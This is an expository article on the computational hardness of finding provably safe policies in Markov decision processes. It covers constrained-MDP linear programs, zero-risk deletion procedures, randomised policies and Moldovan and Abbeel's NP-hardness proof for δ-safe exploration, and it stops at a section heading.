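# The computational hardness of choosing provably safe policies in Markov decision processes

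## Markov decision processes, safe policies and what NP-hard means

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment whose responses are partly random. Researchers in robotics, operations research and reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn by trial and error) use MDPs to work out what an agent should do. If the only aim is to collect as much reward as possible, the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, can be computed quickly. If the policy must also come with a safety guarantee, finding the best one is still easy for some guarantees but NP-hard for others. NP-hard means, roughly, that no known method works quickly on every case, and that most computer scientists believe none exists.

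In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) planned routes for a simulated rover based on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory. That rover can stand on a 45-degree slope without tipping over but starts to slip when it climbs slopes steeper than 5 degrees, so it can roll down a crater wall and be unable to get back out. Operators on Earth cannot stop it in time, because communication lags by 16.6 minutes and the rover can cover about 20 metres before new instructions arrive. Its map is too rough to show which slopes would trap it. The rover would be safe if it stayed parked, but then it could not explore.

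### The model, the policy and its value

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$. For the rover, a state is a square of ground and an action is an attempt to drive to a neighbouring square. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The transition probabilities together are called the *model*. Work on safety usually adds a cost $c(s,a)$, such as energy used or damage done.

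A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the next action. A deterministic policy never randomises ("on square 12, go east"), while a randomised one may go east with probability 0.7 and north otherwise. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy may also use the path so far. For example, if the state records only a rover's position, a policy that depends on the rover's remaining battery charge must use the history. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state in such cases, so that a memoryless policy is enough.

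The *value* of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. For a memoryless policy it satisfies one equation for each state:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big)$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It can also be interpreted as the probability that the run continues for another step, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's model.

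### Five safety requirements

Safety is a property of policies, not of individual states, so a planner cannot ensure it just by ruling out dangerous states. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with a small counterexample. Two policies start with the same action and pass through the same intermediate state, but one preserves a way home with probability 0.8 and the other always ends in a dead end. The shared state is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, because safety depends on how often the agent goes there and what it does next.

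A *safe policy* is a policy that meets some stated requirement, and how hard it is to compute one depends heavily on the requirement. Five requirements matter here. Let $\Pr_\pi$ and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stand for probabilities and averages when the agent follows $\pi$, let $S_t$ and $A_t$ be the state and action at step $t$, and let $B$ be a set of bad states.

1. Never reach a bad state: $\Pr_\pi[S_t\in B\text{ for some }t]=0$.
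2. Reach one with probability at most $\varepsilon$: $\Pr_\pi[S_t\in B\text{ for some }t]\le\varepsilon$.
3. Keep the expected cost within a limit $d$: $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(S_t,A_t)\big]\le d$.
4. Keep the cost of every run within a budget $d$: $\Pr_\pi\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(S_t,A_t)\le d\big]=1$.
5. Remain able to return home with probability at least $\delta$: there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that $\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\Pr(\text{follow }\pi\text{ until time }T,\text{ then }\pi_r,\text{ and reach home})\big]\ge\delta$.

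A *constrained MDP* is an MDP with a limit $d$ on expected cost, which individual runs can still exceed. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Suppose the battery holds 10 units and a route takes 6 units on nine trips out of ten, but 20 on the tenth. Average consumption is 7.4 units, which is within the limit, but the car is stranded on one trip in ten. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a budget for every run as stricter than a limit on the average, because keeping every run within $d$ also keeps the average within $d$, but not the reverse.

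With suitable costs, a limit on expected cost can nevertheless enforce a limit on probability. For a run with steps 0 to $T$, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of $1-\varepsilon/(T+1)$ to each step in an unsafe state and $-\varepsilon/(T+1)$ to each step in a safe one. Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus $\varepsilon$. Requiring the expected total to be at most zero therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\varepsilon$, and the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number. However, a policy can meet the probability limit and still violate the cost limit. For example, a policy that becomes unsafe with probability $\varepsilon/2$ and then stays unsafe for ten steps has an expected count of $5\varepsilon$. This happens because the cost counts every unsafe step.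 If the run ends at the first unsafe state, the expected count equals the probability of becoming unsafe, and the two limits are equivalent.

The return-home requirement is meant to keep the agent out of states it cannot leave, such as a crater floor that does a rover no harm but traps it. The designer does not have to list these states in advance, because the terrain determines which ones are traps. In the formula, $T$ is the moment of recall, which may be random, and $\beta$ is a *belief*, a probability distribution over the models the agent considers possible. The same return policy must be used for all of those models, since the agent does not know which one is true. Moldovan and Abbeel call an outbound policy that meets this requirement *δ-safe*.

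### What the agent knows about the model

In the simplest case, the agent knows the model. Outcomes are still random, but the agent knows all their probabilities and can work out the consequences of a policy before acting.

Often the agent knows only that the model belongs to some known set. A belief assigns a probability to each member of the set, and a policy then has to be safe on average over the belief. If the agent instead has an *ambiguity set*, which has no probabilities, the policy has to be safe even for the worst member. Moldovan and Abbeel use a grid of squares as a simple example of a belief. Each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can always go down but can climb at most one level at a time. Before it has seen a square, it considers all five heights equally likely. An unknown height affects every move into or out of that square, so the uncertainty is correlated across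 states. This correlation is useful for safety because the agent can look at a neighbouring square and learn something about moves it has not yet tried.

In the hardest case, the agent has no such description, or only a weak one, and must learn the model by acting in the environment. Most exploration algorithms with proven guarantees assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that from any state some policy leads to any other, so the agent can recover from every mistake. A crater that the agent cannot leave violates this assumption. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires constraints to hold with probability 1 even during training, so the agent cannot learn about the crater by falling into it.

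### Decision problems, NP and reductions

Complexity theory classifies *decision problems*, which are questions with a yes-or-no answer. For safe planning, the decision problem is whether some policy meets a given safety requirement and has value at least $v$. An algorithm that quickly computed the best safe policy and its value would also settle this question quickly, so finding the best safe policy is at least as hard as the decision problem.

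The class P contains the decision problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The class NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The usual example is 3SAT. An input is a logical formula such as

$$(x\vee y\vee\neg z)\wedge(\neg x\vee z\vee w)\wedge(\neg y\vee\neg z\vee\neg w)$$

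and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every bracket true. Here $x$ and $z$ true and $y$ false will do, whatever $w$ is, and anyone can confirm it by reading the formula once. Finding such a choice is another matter: with 50 variables there are about $10^{15}$ candidates. There is also an asymmetry between the two answers. A "yes" comes with an assignment to show for it, while a "no" has no obvious short proof, and a failed search does not supply one.

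A *polynomial reduction* is a quick translation from one problem into another that preserves the answer. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) uses the example of deciding whether a social network contains a group of a given size whose members are all friends with each other. To translate 3SAT into this problem, we create one person for each entry in each bracket. We make two people friends if they come from different brackets and their entries do not contradict each other, as $x$ and $\neg x$ would. If the formula has $m$ brackets and some assignment satisfies it, then one true entry from each bracket gives $m$ mutual friends. Conversely, $m$ mutual friends must come from $m$ different brackets and have no contradictory entries, so making all their entries true satisfies the formula. The translation is fast because the network has only $3m$ people. A fast program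 for finding such groups would therefore give us a fast program for 3SAT.

A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that logical satisfiability has this property, and 3SAT has it too. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, it is therefore enough to reduce 3SAT to that problem. Reducing the new problem to 3SAT would not prove this. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would prove that P equals NP, which Fortnow confirmed was still an open question in December 2026.

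Some planning problems may be harder still. PSPACE is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most theorists expect it to be larger. It is relevant to planning because policies can depend on history. A memoryless deterministic policy is a table with one row for each state, short enough to serve as a certificate, but a history-dependent policy may need a row for each possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. An algorithm can still go through the histories one at a time and reuse its memory, so such problems can be in PSPACE even when they are not evidently in NP.

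A problem can be NP-hard without requiring exponential time. This distinction became important in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced faster algorithms for 3SAT. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) claims a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables $n$. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, the claims were being independently examined in November and would not settle P versus NP even if they hold up, because such a running time can still outgrow every polynomial. Proofs of NP-hardness do not depend on whether the claims are correct.

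### Worst cases and short descriptions

Hardness describes the worst case over all inputs, so an NP-hard problem may still have an algorithm that is fast on most of the inputs people care about. Fortnow, in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), remarks that satisfiability algorithms are now so good that people rarely meet an instance they can't solve unless they look for one. Some very large instances of the shortest-tour problem, which is also NP-hard, have been solved too. Eurasia Review recounts that Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in 2003. Researchers proved in 2004 that none is shorter, after the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine. A hardness theorem about safe policies therefore rules out a planner that is exact and fast on every input (unless P equals NP), but it doesn't show that finding a safe policy for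 a particular rover on a particular hillside is infeasible.

The result also depends on how one writes the input, since "polynomial" means polynomial in the length of the input. If the input is a table of all transition probabilities, an algorithm may take time proportional to the number of states and still count as fast. The description of a belief can be much shorter than such a table. Twenty unseen squares with five possible heights each take a few lines to describe, but they stand for $5^{20}$ models, about 95 trillion. An algorithm that went through the models one by one could take time polynomial in the length of a full list of models and still be exponential in the length of the description. Numbers raise the same issue on a smaller scale. A budget of one million takes only seven digits to write, so a method whose running time grows in proportion to the budget is exponential in the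 length of the input.

### Checking a policy and finding the best one

Checking whether a given policy is safe is a different task from finding the best safe policy. With a known model and a memoryless policy, checking is fast for the first four requirements. For an expected-cost limit, replacing rewards with costs in the value equation gives a linear system with one equation per state, and solving it gives the expected cost. The same method works for a probability limit if the run ends at the first bad state and the only cost is 1 for arriving there. Following every transition with positive probability from the start shows whether the agent can ever reach a bad state. For a per-run budget over a fixed number of steps, working backwards from the last step gives the highest total cost of any possible run.

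On 50 squares with four moves each, there are $4^{50}$ deterministic memoryless policies, or about $10^{30}$. Having this many candidates does not by itself make finding the best safe policy hard. If the model is known and the agent may randomise, linear programming finds the best policy under an expected-cost limit without checking every candidate. If a policy fits in a short table and an algorithm can quickly check its safety and value, the table is a certificate. The question of whether a good enough safe policy exists is then in NP, which limits how hard it can be.

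The requirement that the agent remain able to return home does not fit this pattern when the agent has only a belief about the model. Checking an outbound policy then requires searching for a return policy that works well enough across all the possible models, which is itself a planning problem. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, even without looking for the one that explores best.

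## What can be computed quickly when the model is known

Moldovan and Abbeel proved their hardness result for an agent that is unsure of the model. An agent that knows the model can plan in time polynomial in the size of the table of transition probabilities under three of the five safety requirements: never reach a bad state, reach one with at most a given probability, or keep the expected cost within a limit. A safety guarantee therefore does not by itself make planning hard.

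### Never reaching a bad state

To find the policies that are certain to avoid the bad states, a planner can delete everything that might lead to one:

1. Delete the bad states.
2. Delete every action that has a chance, however small, of leading to a deleted state.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing more to delete.

For example, suppose a rover has five possible locations, and only the crater is bad. The ground on the slope and the ledge is loose, so the rover cannot wait there.

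| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Base | wait | Base |
| Base | drive up | Ridge |
| Base | take the short cut | Slope |
| Ridge | drive back | Base |
| Ridge | descend | Slope |
| Slope | cross | Ledge |
| Slope | slide | Ledge (0.9) or Crater (0.1) |
| Ledge | squeeze past | Base (0.99) or Crater (0.01) |

After deleting the crater, the planner deletes "slide" and "squeeze past", because both can end there. The ledge then has no actions left, so the planner deletes it too. On the second pass it deletes "cross", which leads to the ledge. This leaves the slope with no actions, so the planner deletes the slope as well. On the third pass it deletes "take the short cut" and "descend", which lead to the slope. The base and the ridge still have actions, so the process stops, and the rover may wait at the base, drive up to the ridge and drive back. Crossing the slope can't put the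 rover in the crater directly, but it leads to a ledge that the rover can leave only by risking the crater. If the rover could park on the ledge, the table would need a "wait" action there, and the planner would keep both the ledge and the slope.

A policy that starts in a surviving state is safe if and only if it never takes a deleted action. Surviving actions lead only to surviving states, so a policy that uses only them never reaches a bad state. A deleted action may lead to a deleted state, and from there every policy has some chance of reaching a bad state, because each available action may lead to a state that the planner deleted earlier, and the deletions started with the bad states. If the start state was deleted, no safe policy exists.

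With $n$ states and $m$ possible transitions, each pass checks at most $m$ transitions. Each pass except the last deletes at least one state, so there are at most $n$ passes and about $nm$ steps in total. A program that keeps a count of the actions left in each state can check each transition only once, which reduces the total to about $m$ steps.

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the same procedure in a different form in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. They start with the bad states and keep adding any state in which every action might lead into the set. They point out that the planner only has to know which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. A rough model is therefore good enough, as long as it includes every transition that can happen.

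What remains after the deletions is a smaller MDP in which every policy is safe, so the planner can maximise reward there and ignore safety. This is ordinary planning, which linear programming solves in polynomial time, as Littman, Dean and Kaelbling note in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013). (A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities.)

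The method's weakness is that it treats a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster the same as an even chance. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, observe that ruling out every action with any chance of disaster may rule out most actions. If each of a rover's moves has a tiny probability of wrecking it, the method deletes every move. The designer then has to accept some risk and decide how much.

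### The lowest achievable probability of disaster

Let $x_s$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Let $B$ be the set of bad states and $W$ the set of states that survive the deletions. Then

$$x_s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in B\\ 0 & \text{if } s\in W\\ \displaystyle\min_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{s'} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

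In the rover example, the base and the ridge have value 0 and the crater has value 1. The ledge has value $0.01\times 1+0.99\times 0=0.01$. On the slope, crossing gives 0.01 and sliding gives $0.1+0.9\times 0.01=0.109$, so the slope's value is the smaller of the two, 0.01.

The planner has to run the deletion procedure first because the equations can have several solutions without the second line. Waiting at the base leaves the rover there, so that action only requires $x_{\text{base}}$ to equal itself. Without that second line, setting both the base and the ridge to 0.5 also satisfies every equation, even though the true risk there is zero.

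To solve the equations by linear programming, we fix the values in $B$ and $W$ and maximise the sum of all the $x_s$, subject to

$$x_s\le\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{s'}\quad\text{for every other state } s \text{ and every action } a.$$

Each action gives an upper bound on $x_s$, and maximising the sum raises each $x_s to the smallest of these bounds, which is the minimum in the equations. The program has one variable per state and one inequality per state and action, so its size is polynomial in the size of the table. Choosing a minimising action in each state gives a deterministic, memoryless policy that achieves the lowest risk from every state at once. A policy that keeps the probability of disaster at or below $\varepsilon$ exists if and only if the value of the start state is at most $\varepsilon$.

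An alternative, *value iteration*, scales better. It starts with $x_s=1$ in the bad states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly replaces each $x_s$ outside $B$ and $W$ with the right-hand side of its equation. After $n$ rounds, $x_s$ is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state within $n$ steps. These numbers approach the true probability from below, so a planner that stops too early underestimates the risk.

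Value iteration usually stops when no value changes by more than some small amount, but the error can be larger than that amount. Forejt and colleagues show this with a system that attempts a task and can retry after some failures. The best achievable probability of success is exactly 0.75. With a threshold of 0.001, value iteration stops after 23 rounds at 0.74849, an error of 0.00151. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the standard tools had no sound stopping rule until about a decade ago. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) fixes this by computing an upper bound as well as a lower one, so the planner can stop when the two are close enough. The upper bound is the one to report for a safety claim.

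Linear programming has the better theoretical guarantee, since it gives exact answers in polynomial time, but *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* finds that it often performs worse than other methods beyond a few thousand states. Forejt and colleagues left it out of their benchmarks because it could not handle models of that size. In their tests, value iteration solved a network protocol model with 1.87 million states in 16.6 seconds, but needed 369 seconds and 70,681 rounds for a consensus protocol with only 166,016 states, so the number of states alone is a poor guide to running time. Forejt and colleagues also tested *policy iteration*, which starts with any deterministic policy and keeps switching to better actions. It examined at most 52 policies in each of their eight test problems, although the number of possible policies is exponential in the number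 of states.

For ordinary discounted planning, value iteration runs in polynomial time only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is fixed. Littman and colleagues give a worst case in which the number of rounds grows in proportion to $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$. Moving $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds one digit to the input but multiplies this quantity by 15. Linear programming runs in polynomial time even when $\gamma$ is not fixed.

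The lowest-risk policy is often undesirable. In the example, the rover has zero risk if it waits at the base forever. Suppose the short cut is scientifically valuable and the designer accepts a 0.05 probability of losing the rover. Each round trip by the short cut has a risk of 0.01, so five trips have a total risk of $1-0.99^5$, or about 0.049, and a sixth raises it to about 0.059. Whether the rover may take the short cut therefore depends on how often it has already done so, and a fixed list of permitted actions no longer describes all the safe policies. To trade reward against risk, the planner must track how often a policy takes each action.

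### The linear program for a constrained MDP

A constrained MDP, which has a limit $d$ on expected cost, can be solved using this kind of count. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as being about a single controller with several objectives. For example, a network operator might maximise throughput subject to a limit on average delay.

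The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{S_t=s,\,A_t=a\}\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, the best policy comes from this linear program:

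$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a q(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\,q(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,\\
& q(s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.
\end{aligned}$$

The objective is the expected total reward, which is the expected number of times the agent takes each action multiplied by that action's reward, summed over all actions. The first constraint, *flow conservation*, requires that the agent act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. The second constraint keeps the expected cost within the limit. Each further limit, such as one on energy or wear, adds another constraint of the same form.

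Once we have the best $q$, we can read off the policy by asking what share of the visits to each state goes to each action:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{q(s,a)}{\sum_b q(s,b)}$$

If the denominator is zero, the agent never visits that state, so any choice will do. Moldovan and Abbeel, who stated this program in an earlier workshop version of their paper, choose uniformly at random in such states.

The change of variables makes the problem linear because expected reward and cost are both weighted sums of the entries of $q$. If we used the action probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ as variables instead, the probability of being in a given state after ten steps would involve products of up to ten of them, and the expected reward would be nonlinear.

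The possible values of $q$ form a *polytope*, a bounded shape with flat sides, like a polygon or a cube but usually in many more dimensions. Its sides are flat because each constraint is a linear equation or inequality. It is bounded because adding up the flow equations over all states gives $\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)=1/(1-\gamma)$, so no entry can grow without limit. The cost limit adds one more linear inequality, so the values of $q$ that also satisfy it still form a polytope. If that polytope isn't empty, it contains a best point, as *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes.

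The linear program is also exact, because every policy has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow equations, and every solution of these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states this correspondence for runs of fixed length, where $q$ needs a separate entry for each time step and the policy may depend on the step. For runs without discounting or a fixed end, *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) shows that the linear program and the constrained problem have the same optimum under some technical conditions.

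The undiscounted version matters when the limit is on the probability of disaster, where the only cost is 1 for reaching a bad state. With discounting, a disaster at step 100 counts for only $\gamma^{100}$, so a policy can meet the cost limit even though its true probability of disaster exceeds it. The discounted cost is the right quantity if $\gamma$ is the probability that the run continues for another step, because the run then often ends before a disaster at step 100 can happen.

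For a rover on 50 squares with four moves each, the program has 200 variables and 51 constraints, not counting the requirement that no variable be negative.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Consider a single decision between two actions. "Slow" earns a reward of 1 and carries no risk. "Fast" earns 2 and causes a disaster with probability 0.1. The designer will accept a probability of disaster of at most 0.05. The linear program is

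$$\text{maximise } q_{\text{slow}}+2q_{\text{fast}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_{\text{slow}}+q_{\text{fast}}=1,\quad 0.1\,q_{\text{fast}}\le 0.05,\quad q_{\text{slow}},q_{\text{fast}}\ge 0.$$

The expected reward is $1+q_{\text{fast}}$, so the planner should make $q_{\text{fast}}$ as large as the risk limit allows, which is 0.5. The best policy chooses slow and fast with equal probability. It earns 1.5 on average, and its probability of disaster is exactly 0.05. Among deterministic policies, "always fast" breaks the limit, so the best is "always slow", which earns 1.

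Without the risk limit, the feasible set is a line segment with "always slow" at one end and "always fast" at the other. A linear program over this segment has an optimal solution at a corner, and both corners are deterministic policies. The limit cuts the segment in the middle, which creates a new corner at the half-and-half policy. The same happens in larger MDPs. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) shows that with $J$ limits there is an optimal mixture of at most $J+1$ deterministic memoryless policies. With a single limit, a mixture of at most two is therefore enough.

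A limit on expected cost also rules out the usual way of solving an MDP over a fixed number of steps, which is to work backwards from the last step and pick the best action in each state separately. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the principle behind this method may fail under constraints. How much risk the agent should take in one state depends on how much it takes in the others, so the planner has to choose actions for all states together.

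Whether the half-and-half policy is acceptable depends on what the designer meant by the limit. The probability of disaster is 0.05 before the agent makes its random choice, but it rises to 0.1, twice the limit, if the agent chooses fast. The average is the relevant figure for a company that sends out thousands of delivery robots and cares about the total number of accidents. A passenger whose car has just chosen fast may care more about the 0.1. If the limit must also hold after the random choice, the designer has to use slow and accept a reward of 1.

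Banning randomisation also means that the best achievable reward no longer rises steadily with the risk limit. With randomisation, each extra 0.01 of permitted risk adds 0.1 to the best reward, until the limit reaches 0.1 and the agent can always choose fast. Without it, the best reward stays at 1 until the limit reaches 0.1, then jumps to 2.

### The assumptions behind the fast methods

The linear program for a constrained MDP depends on four assumptions, and dropping any of them can change the complexity of the problem.

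The agent knows the model. The transition probabilities appear in the flow equations as fixed numbers. If there are two possible models, the same policy has a different occupancy measure in each, say $q_1$ and $q_2$. An agent that can't tell the models apart has to use the same action probabilities in both, which means

$$q_1(s,a)\sum_b q_2(s,b)=q_2(s,a)\sum_b q_1(s,b).$$

This equation multiplies variables, so the problem is no longer a linear program. That alone does not prove the problem is hard, but *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) cites an NP-hardness result for just two models that holds even if no run can return to a state it has left.

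The input lists the states one by one. If it described them more compactly, the same method could take time exponential in the length of the description. Complicated safety requirements can cause a similar increase in running time. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) covers requirements written as logical formulas, such as "visit the charging station before entering the tunnel". For the logic used by PRISM, a common program for checking such requirements, the running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

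The constraint applies to an expectation or a single probability. An occupancy measure contains only averages over runs, so it can't guarantee that every run stays within a budget. To enforce such a budget, the planner can include the remaining budget in the state, but this multiplies the number of states by the number of values the remaining budget can take.

Finally, the agent is allowed to randomise. If it were not, only some points of the polytope would correspond to permitted policies, and the point halfway between two of them usually would not. The planner would then have to find the best of a set of separate points, which can be NP-hard even when the model is known and there is only one cost limit.

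## Why checking for a safe way home is NP-hard

The linear program for a constrained MDP needs exact transition probabilities, but the requirement that the agent remain able to return home is meant for an agent that doesn't know them. Moldovan and Abbeel's proof that planning under this requirement is NP-hard establishes less than their theorem states and works only at extremely low safety levels. A different construction based on the same idea removes both limitations.

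### The definition of a δ-safe policy

Moldovan and Abbeel call a belief ergodic if, for any two states, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second with probability 1, averaged over the belief. Many physical systems are not ergodic. A robot helicopter cannot recover from a crash, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift cannot get back up. Even a sturdy machine usually has a tiny chance of being broken by an unlucky sequence of events, so strictly requiring ergodicity would rule out most environments. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore place the requirement on the policy instead of the environment. The agent may use only policies that leave it able to return home with some probability δ, which the user chooses.

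The definition has five ingredients:

- The *home state* $s_0$ is where the agent starts and where it must be able to return.
- The *outbound policy* $\pi_o$ is the one the agent follows while it explores.
- The *recall time* $T$ is the moment when exploration ends, perhaps because fuel is running low. Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the recall comes with the same probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, but a fixed time is also possible.
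- The *return policy* $\pi_r$ is the one the agent follows after the recall, from whatever state $S_T$ it has reached.
- The *belief* $\beta$ is a probability distribution over the possible models $P$.

The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[\,\Pr{}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}(\text{the agent reaches } s_0)\,\big]\Big]\ \ge\ \delta .$$

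The innermost term is the probability that the return policy succeeds in a given model from a given state. The middle expectation averages this over the states the agent may be in when it is recalled, and the outer one averages over the models. For example, suppose that a rover, when recalled, is on a plain with probability 0.6 and in a valley with probability 0.4. It can always drive home from the plain, but the only ramp out of the valley has an even chance of being too steep. The rover gets home with probability $0.6+0.4\times 0.5=0.8$, so its outbound policy is 0.8-safe but not 0.9-safe. If the belief is ergodic, every outbound policy is δ-safe for every δ, so the requirement has no effect.

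Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe a δ-safe policy as one that we could stop at any time and still get the agent home with probability δ. Their formula is weaker because it also averages over the recall time. With $\gamma=0.99$, the recall comes before step 230 with probability just over 0.9, so a policy that stays close to home until step 230 and then drives into a crater is still 0.9-safe. To make the guarantee hold at every moment, a designer has to impose it separately for each recall time.

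### One return policy for all models

The definition fixes the return policy before averaging over models, so the same policy has to work in enough of them. Moldovan and Abbeel give small counterexamples to three simpler definitions of safety. The first, a list of safe states and actions, fails because safety depends on the whole policy. The second allows a separate return policy for each model, and the third uses an average model for planning.

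The definition that allows a separate return policy for each model requires only that, with probability at least δ, some return policy is certain to work in the true model. In the counterexample, the agent goes from its start state to a state B, and there are two equally likely models. The way back is through a state U in one model and a state L in the other. Both models have a way back, so this definition counts the trip as perfectly safe. But the agent does not know which model is true. If a wrong turn is final, the agent gets home with probability 0.5 whichever way it chooses, even if it chooses at random.

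The average model is a single model in which each transition has its expected probability under the belief. The counterexample has three states and two equally likely models, and one policy is safe in the average model but unsafe under the belief. This can happen, for example, when the only way home is through a door that is equally likely to be unlocked or permanently locked. In the average model, each push independently opens the door with probability 0.5, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get through eventually. In reality, every push has the same result as the first, so the agent gets home with probability 0.5.

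Both definitions would make safety easier to check. Methods for known models apply directly to the average model. If each model may have its own return policy, a planner can draw a few thousand models at random, look for a return policy in each one separately, and count how often it succeeds. A single return policy for the whole belief is harder to find because it has to do well across all the models.

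### From 3SAT to a way home

The theorem is that, for a given home state, recall time and belief, it is NP-hard to decide whether any δ-safe policy exists. Moldovan and Abbeel prove it by translating 3SAT into this question. The brackets of a 3SAT formula are called *clauses*, and the entries in them *literals*. For a formula with $n$ clauses and $m$ variables, the translation goes as follows:

1. Create a home state $D$ and a second state $S$, with a move from $D$ to $S$.
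2. For each clause, create a layer of three states, one for each literal.
3. Add moves from $S$ to every state in the first layer, from every state in each layer to every state in the next, and from every state in the last layer to $D$.
4. Make the moves out of a literal's state succeed only if that literal is true. If it is false, the agent stays where it is. Moves out of $S$ and $D$ always succeed.
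5. Let the belief give equal probability to all $2^m$ ways of making the variables true or false.

The agent may also choose to stay in any state. The translation is fast because the result has $3n+2$ states and $9n-2$ moves between different states, and the belief, which covers $2^m$ models, can be described in a line or two as $m$ independent fair coins.

Under the outbound policy "go from $D$ to $S$, then stay there", the agent is in $S$ whenever the recall comes after the start. Whether the policy is δ-safe therefore depends only on how likely the agent is to get from $S$ back to $D$. Every way back takes the agent through one state in each layer, so the agent picks one literal from each clause and reaches $D$ if all of those literals are true.

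Take the formula

$$(x\vee y\vee\neg z)\wedge(\neg x\vee y\vee w).$$

It has two layers and four variables, so there are nine routes and 16 models. The table gives the probability that each route succeeds.

| First layer | then $\neg x$ | then $y$ | then $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $y$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $\neg z$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The route through $x$ and then $w$ works only if both variables are true, which happens in 4 of the 16 models. The route through $x$ and then $\neg x$ fails in every model, because $x$ can't be both true and false. The best route goes through $y$ both times, so it depends on only one variable: if the agent gets through the first $y$, it also gets through the second. In general, a route that uses $k$ distinct literals succeeds with probability $2^{-k}$ if no two contradict each other, and 0 otherwise.

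A more elaborate return policy would not do better. When a literal is false, every move out of its state fails, so the agent cannot back up and try another literal. While the agent can still move, it has learned only that the literals so far were true, which its route already assumed. Randomising between routes doesn't help either, because a mixture succeeds no more often than its best route.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the agent can pick a literal from each clause that is true under that assignment. These literals cannot contradict each other, and they involve at most $m$ variables, so the route succeeds with probability at least $2^{-m}$. Conversely, if a route contains no contradiction, making all of its literals true and giving the remaining variables any values satisfies the formula. So if the formula is unsatisfiable, every route contains a contradiction and the agent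 never gets home. The outbound policy is therefore $2^{-m}$-safe if and only if the formula is satisfiable, which means a fast way to check δ-safety would also give a fast way to solve 3SAT.

In the average model, each move out of a literal's state succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying gets home with probability 1 whether or not the formula has a satisfying assignment.

### Two limitations of the proof

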